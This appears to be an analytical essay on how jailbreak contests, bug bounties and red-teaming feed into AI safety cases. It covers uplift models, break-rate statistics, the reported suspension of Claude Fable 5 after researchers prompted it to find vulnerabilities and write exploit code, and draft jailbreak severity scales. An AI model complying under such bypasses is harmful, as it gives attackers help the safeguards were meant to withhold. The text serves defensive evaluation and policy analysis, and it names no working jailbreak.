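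1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which threat actors, and under which assumptions.
2. List the safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful help, some keep threat actors from using the system at all, and some keep the defences effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, for instance from red-teaming, recorded requests or automated attacks, and have outsiders either collect the evidence or assess it.
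4. Plan to repeat the assessment regularly.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim, show the reasoning to third parties, and ideally publish a redacted version.

A public challenge supplies evidence for step 3, where the institute names bug bounty platforms as a possible outside source. But the developer must complete step 1 before anyone can judge whether that evidence is sufficient. If a system holds for 3,700 hours in a contest, the result may be ample evidence for a requirement about lone novices but nearly worthless for one about a well-funded team.

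### From hours of attack to risk

Clymer and colleagues show what a finished safety case might look like. Their hypothetical developer claims that its AI assistant does not raise the risk from some class of misuse above a threshold, which it might state in expected deaths or financial damage per year. The developer supports this with three claims: the assistant can add to the risk only by helping novices along one pathway, the safeguards and the developer's procedures keep the risk from that pathway below the threshold, and the safeguards will stay in place.

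To support the claim about the pathway, the developer gives a red team a set of harmful requests and grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model). For each red-teamer, it plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards. Clymer and colleagues call this plot a safeguard evasion cost curve.

The curve then goes into an uplift model. Uplift means how much more able an attacker becomes through access to the AI model, and here the developer measures it as added risk. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year (a), the damage from a successful one (D), how long attackers are willing to keep working (a distribution f), and the chance of success after time t (p). The annual risk is

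R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The developer calculates this for a world without the assistant and again for a world with the guarded assistant, and the difference is the uplift. Safeguards enter the calculation by delaying the attacker. If a novice makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days with an unguarded model. Evading the safeguards for those requests takes an additional time E(r), so

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q).

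An attacker facing safeguards can reach the same chance of success as one without them, but it takes longer, and some attackers give up first.

An invented example shows how a contest result would affect the risk. Suppose a project needs 60 requests, half of the remaining attackers give up every ten days, and eight hours of jailbreaking take up one day. The example ignores the risk that exists without the assistant.

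- If each request takes two hours of jailbreaking, the safeguards add 15 days, and the risk is 35% of what it would be with an unguarded model.
- If the attacker spends 50 hours finding a universal jailbreak, the average for the February demo's successful participants, and nothing after that, the safeguards add about six days. The risk is 65% of the unguarded level.
- If the attacker copies a published universal jailbreak that needs no further work, the safeguards add nothing and the risk is 100% of the unguarded level.

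Suppose only one attacker in 339 can find the jailbreak and the others get no help. The average risk is about 0.2% of the unguarded level while the finder keeps the jailbreak secret, and rises to 100% of that level once everyone has it. In this example, the difficulty of finding a jailbreak matters much less than whether it spreads and how long it keeps working, and a contest doesn't measure either of those.

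Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say some of its assumptions are false, although a developer can make all of them conservative. The model assumes that attempts are independent, which is false when many attackers use the same published jailbreak. It also assumes that the number of attempts per year is fixed, but news of a jailbreak could well encourage more people to try. They also warn that an evaluation with too many conservative choices could "cry wolf" and burden developers for no reason.

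In the last part of Clymer and colleagues' scheme, the developer keeps testing after launch and promises to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within one month if the model predicts that risk will cross the threshold. They simulate the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly appears and the safeguards stop working. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because attackers need time to finish what they have started, so responding within one month is soon enough.

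The paper calls the one-month period arbitrary. A month would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause great harm within days, and the paper leaves such fast threats as an open problem. The argument is therefore easier to make for a biological weapon that takes months to build than for a cyberattack that a model could help carry out in an afternoon.

### Which premises a contest can meet

A developer can use a contest as the red-team evidence in such a case only if several premises hold. The table lists the main ones from Clymer and colleagues' case and how far a typical open challenge meets each.

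| Premise | Does an open challenge meet it? |
|---|---|
| The requests represent what attackers on the pathway would ask | Rarely. Organisers use five to ten questions, partly chosen because they are safe to show |
| The tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones | Only if the organiser tests the product itself or a weaker version |
| Red-teamers are more able, on average, than the threat actor | Probably, if the threat actor is a novice; no, if it is an expert team |
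| Red-teamers have at least the attacker's resources and information | Partly. It depends on what the organiser reveals and what tools entrants own |
| Red-teamers have good reason to try hard | Doubtful at the pay of the early contests |
| The model behaves in the test as it does in use | Usually |
| Separate tests of bans and other layers are conservative | No |
| The uplift model does not understate the risk | No. This rests on expert judgement |
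| The safeguards will stay in place | No |

An organiser could meet more of these conditions with some planning. For fields with many routes to harm, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks where a model's help is especially easy to extract, or tasks that closely resemble innocent work. If attackers can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with the harder ones. A contest with eight questions of this kind would support a broader conclusion than one with eight of average difficulty.

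The premise about the tested safeguards also limits how a developer may use the attacks it collects. The hypothetical developer trains against its red team's attacks only through the patching that every attacker faces. Training on them in other ways could make the defence unusually good at stopping its testers while leaving it weak against everyone else. A company would have this problem if it trained a classifier on all its entrants' prompts, then invited the same entrants back and reported that they did worse.

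Clymer and colleagues don't rely on a contest alone. Their red team, made up of contractors and participants in a public bounty, keeps attacking throughout the deployment. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the purpose of this red teaming as a continuous signal of risk. A bounty could give that signal, but a one-week contest gives only a single reading.

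### Three possible break rates

A developer also needs to know how much a contest result should change its mind. Suppose it thinks a new system could be robust, with one universal jailbreak per 10,000 hours of attack on average, middling, with one per 3,000 hours, or fragile, with one per 500. The developer then runs a contest with 3,700 hours of attack, about as many as the February demo received under Anthropic's narrower count.

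If breaks occur at a constant rate, the robust system has a 69% chance of getting through the contest unbroken, the middling system 29% and the fragile one 0.06%. An unbroken result therefore favours the robust system over the fragile one by about 1,100 to 1, but over the middling one by only 2.4 to 1.

The chance of exactly one break is 26% for the robust system, 36% for the middling one and 0.45% for the fragile one. One break therefore favours the middling system over the robust one by only 1.4 to 1. It is strong evidence that the system is not the fragile one, which would be expected to break about seven times in that period.

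The table shows what the developer should believe after various results if it began by considering the three possibilities equally likely.

| Result | Robust (1 per 10,000 hours) | Middling (1 per 3,000) | Fragile (1 per 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No break in 3,700 hours | 70% | 30% | 0.06% |
| Exactly one break in 3,700 hours | 41% | 58% | 0.7% |
| Exactly four breaks in 3,700 hours | 0.5% | 27% | 73% |
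| At least one break in 3,700 hours, number unknown | 15% | 35% | 50% |
| No break in 1,000 hours | 52% | 41% | 8% |

Surviving a contest of this size without a successful jailbreak nearly rules out that a system is fragile, but it is little evidence about whether the system is highly robust. A developer would need about 12,800 hours without a successful jailbreak for the evidence to favour the robust system over the middling one by 20 to 1. Even the robust system would have only a 28% chance of lasting that long.

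The conclusion also depends on starting beliefs. A sceptic who began with a 10% chance that the system was robust, 60% that it was middling and 30% that it was fragile would still think it was probably middling after a hold, with a 72% chance. She and the optimist would agree only that it wasn't fragile.

Announcing that a challenge was broken, without saying how many times, can mislead. In the table's row for an unknown number of breaks, the fragile system becomes the most likely of the three, but a count of one makes it very unlikely. The count depends on the definition of a break. The demo had one universal jailbreak but four full passes, and those counts are at opposite ends of the table.

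The calculation takes the constant rate for granted, although breaks in the demo came late, and it applies only to attackers like the entrants.

### After a hold

When no one finds a jailbreak during a challenge, the developer should change only one number in the safety case, the lower bound on the hours needed to find one. By the rule of three, 3,700 hours without a jailbreak support a bound of about 1,230 hours per jailbreak. The parts of the case about how easily a second person could use a jailbreak, whether the company's monitors would notice it, and how soon a patch would follow should stay the same, because this result is no evidence about them.

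Anthropic used such a result when it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, announcing that an external bug bounty had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". A thousand hours without a universal jailbreak support an upper bound of only about one per 330 hours. In the three-way comparison, they favour a robust system over a fragile one by less than 7 to 1, and over a middling one by 1.3 to 1. On its own, this would be weak support for releasing a model that Anthropic considered a significant risk without safeguards.

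Anthropic had evidence besides the bounty. An outside partner tried harmful single-turn requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. External red teams had also found no universal jailbreak for long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, although Anthropic disclosed that the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one "within a brief initial testing window". That disclosure should probably have changed a reader's confidence more than the bounty did, because skilled people had made progress in a short time.

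The company said that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, and that it aimed to make the remaining ones take enough time and effort that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. The bounty is evidence only about how much time and effort they take.

By September the wording had changed. Anthropic writes in the system card for Fable 5.1, the successor model, that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". This is a different standard from "no universal jailbreaks" at the earlier launch, and it may be looser, because a broad jailbreak that gives attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere might not count as critical.

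### After a fall

How a successful jailbreak should change a safety case depends first on what the developer claimed. If the developer claimed that no universal jailbreak exists, which no contest could have established, a single one refutes the claim and the developer must withdraw it.

If the developer claimed that breaking the system takes a lot of effort, the effect of a result is less obvious. Suppose the claim is that attackers find at most one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, and a contest runs for 3,700 hours. Finding no universal jailbreaks would establish the claim with 95% confidence, and finding eight or more would refute it with similar confidence. Anything from one to seven, including the one found in the demo, would neither establish nor refute it.

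The developer bears the burden of proof in a safety case because the case has to justify releasing the system. After one break, it should therefore lower its claim to what the data still support, about one break per 780 hours, and check whether the uplift model still gives an acceptable risk at that rate. If it does, the developer's conclusion still holds, though with somewhat less confidence.

The developer next considers severity and ease of sharing. It can measure ease of sharing directly by giving the winning strategy to testers who have never seen it and timing how long they take to get useful answers.

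How fast the developer notices and fixes the weakness may matter as much as how rare such weaknesses are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that hobbyists attack a product for 10,000 hours a month and publish every universal jailbreak they find. The robust system would average one new public jailbreak a month, the middling one about three, and the fragile one twenty.

| Time from publication to repair | Robust: share of time with a working public jailbreak | Middling | Fragile |
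|---|---|---|---|
| Five days | 15% | 43% | 96% |
| One day | 3% | 11% | 49% |

A moderately robust system that is repaired in one day is exposed for less of the time than a robust system that is repaired in five. It is hard to distinguish these two systems with a 3,700-hour contest, but a developer whose defence has just been broken can measure its own repair time if it records when its monitors first flagged the winning attack and when a fix reached users.

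### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The most drastic response to a jailbreak so far was a US government order, and no contest was involved. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, the government barred foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, and Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, the company shut both models down for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

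Anthropic said that day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It explained more at the end of the month in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt the model that got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report and issued the order.

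Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, gives a different cause, a jailbreak that the well-known hacker Pliny the Liberator had published days earlier. Hall writes for 0DIN, a company that buys and catalogues jailbreaks, and he posted this two weeks before Anthropic named the Amazon report. He cites no source for the connection, so Anthropic's account seems more likely to be right, though Anthropic is not a neutral source.

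Anthropic argues the bypass was minor. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic also says the bypass stayed within what it calls the safety margin. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a dangerous request has to look very innocent to get through. An attacker can get past the classifier within this margin without obtaining anything the company really wants to withhold.

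That distinction is reasonable, and it matters for contests too. An organiser who picks target questions from inside the margin will record successful jailbreaks that endanger nobody. But a regulator could reply that the method matters more than the output, since a trick that extracts a harmless bug could later extract a harmful one. Anthropic answers that the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities. It also reports that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

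The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during routine coding. As with any patch, that figure measures protection against an attack the company already knew about.

The bounty result still held on the day the controls ended, as nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. But the government had acted on a narrow jailbreak, the Amazon method, which was not the kind of failure Anthropic had tested for. Other narrow jailbreaks worked too. Hall reports that 11 from 0DIN's catalogue succeeded on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. This looks like real progress, but the suspension cut the test short, and Hall doesn't say how harmful the results were or how he treated requests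 that Fable 5 automatically passes to Opus 4.8.

If Anthropic and the government had agreed in advance on what the safeguards had to achieve, as step 1 of the AI Security Institute's process requires, they could at least have argued about whether the Amazon method violated that requirement. Anthropic concedes that governments have no agreed standard for when to act. The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that questions about how to assess future jailbreaks remained after the models returned.

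### Scales of severity

Anthropic's proposal was a common scale. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft that rates jailbreaks for cyberattacks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. The rating adds up scores on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- On how many different targets or tasks does it work?
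- How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique?

If the jailbreak gives no advantage over existing tools, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors may raise the total but not lower it. They might raise it if no quick repair is possible, or if the jailbreak has already revealed a serious flaw in widely used software.

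The Frontier Model Forum's draft scale for the whole industry followed in November. It uses nearly the same four questions and groups them into severity and likelihood. Tom's Hardware reports that the score for advantage over existing tools sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. A jailbreak gets the top score for advantage if it makes the model about as capable in an attack as it would be without safeguards. For the top score in scope, it only has to work for two entirely unrelated kinds of attack, a far lower bar than the "great majority of requests" in the usual definition of a universal jailbreak. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes this version as an initial release, open to comments until 21 December. The Forum advises against relying on it before then.

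Both scales measure how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do without it, so a jailbreak's score can fall as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. This is sensible, since the jailbreak would no longer give an attacker anything they couldn't get elsewhere.

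However, a moving baseline means that one developer's weak safeguards can lower the score of a jailbreak against another developer's model. If attackers can already get the same help from a poorly defended competitor, a jailbreak of a well defended model scores zero, and its developer has less incentive to fix it. FAR.AI subtitled its leaderboard announcement "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model", and under these scales the weakest model would determine the ratings as well as the risk. The Forum does say that a zero doesn't mean developers can ignore a jailbreak.

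By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would rate CJS-0. Supporters of the scale can take this as proof that it would have prevented an expensive overreaction. Sceptics will point out that Anthropic wrote the scale after the incident and that the decisive fact comes from its own tests. The remedy is for someone else to run those tests, and Anthropic has promised government partners early access to its models and safeguards for that purpose.

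The scales would improve reporting on contests in which someone finds a jailbreak. The term "universal jailbreak" mainly describes scope, and the hours spent in a contest give some indication of how hard the technique is to find, but organisers seldom report how much the winner's answers would add to what attackers already have, or how easily someone else could use the method. Both scales cover only cyberattacks, whereas most challenges have concerned biological and chemical weapons. The scales also can't be applied when nobody finds a jailbreak, so they can't replace a count of the hours spent looking.

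### Should a fall stop deployment?

There is a good case for suspending a model after any successful jailbreak until its developer has fixed the weakness. A break proves that a weakness exists, and the developer cannot know who else has found it. Early judgements of severity are uncertain, and the company making them loses money every day the model is offline. Narrow jailbreaks can be dangerous too, as AI Frontiers argues, and Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. If the possible harm is a pandemic, losing a chatbot for a few weeks is much less serious.

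Anthropic and others in the industry reply that they expect their safeguards to be broken and plan for it. The AI Security Institute has broken every system it has tested, so a rule that suspends a model after any break would eventually suspend every model. Suppose the robust system from the earlier example is broken once for every month it is online, and each break takes it offline for 19 days, as long as users went without Fable 5. Legitimate users, including people who defend computer networks, would be without it about 39% of the time, unless repairs made breaks less frequent.

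A rule that one winning entry must shut down a product would also discourage testing. Developers would have a strong reason to hold no contest, or to set winning conditions that nobody could meet. The weaknesses would remain, and developers would learn of them later.

These objections rule out automatic suspension, but they don't justify continuing after every break. A developer can excuse any result by saying it was expected, unless it stated beforehand how many breaks it expected, how serious they would be, and how long repairs would take.

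Under Clymer and colleagues' scheme, a fall gives the developer a limited time to bring the predicted risk back under the threshold. If it can't do so by the deadline, it must restrict access. The deadline has to suit the threat.

Anthropic has adopted parts of this. It has promised to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, to notify the government of significant findings, and to begin mitigations immediately when it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. But its example of that class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, whereas in a safety case the developer acts on a forecast, before the harm occurs. Anthropic's announcement also doesn't give a severity level at which the company would withdraw a model itself.

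Before a contest opens, a developer could publish the claim the contest is meant to test, the number and severity of breaks that would defeat that claim, and the deadline for a repair, after which it would restrict access. It could also name an outside body to decide whether a break qualifies. For the demo, the developer might have announced that one universal jailbreak in a week would lead to retraining, and that eight would keep the system out of a product.
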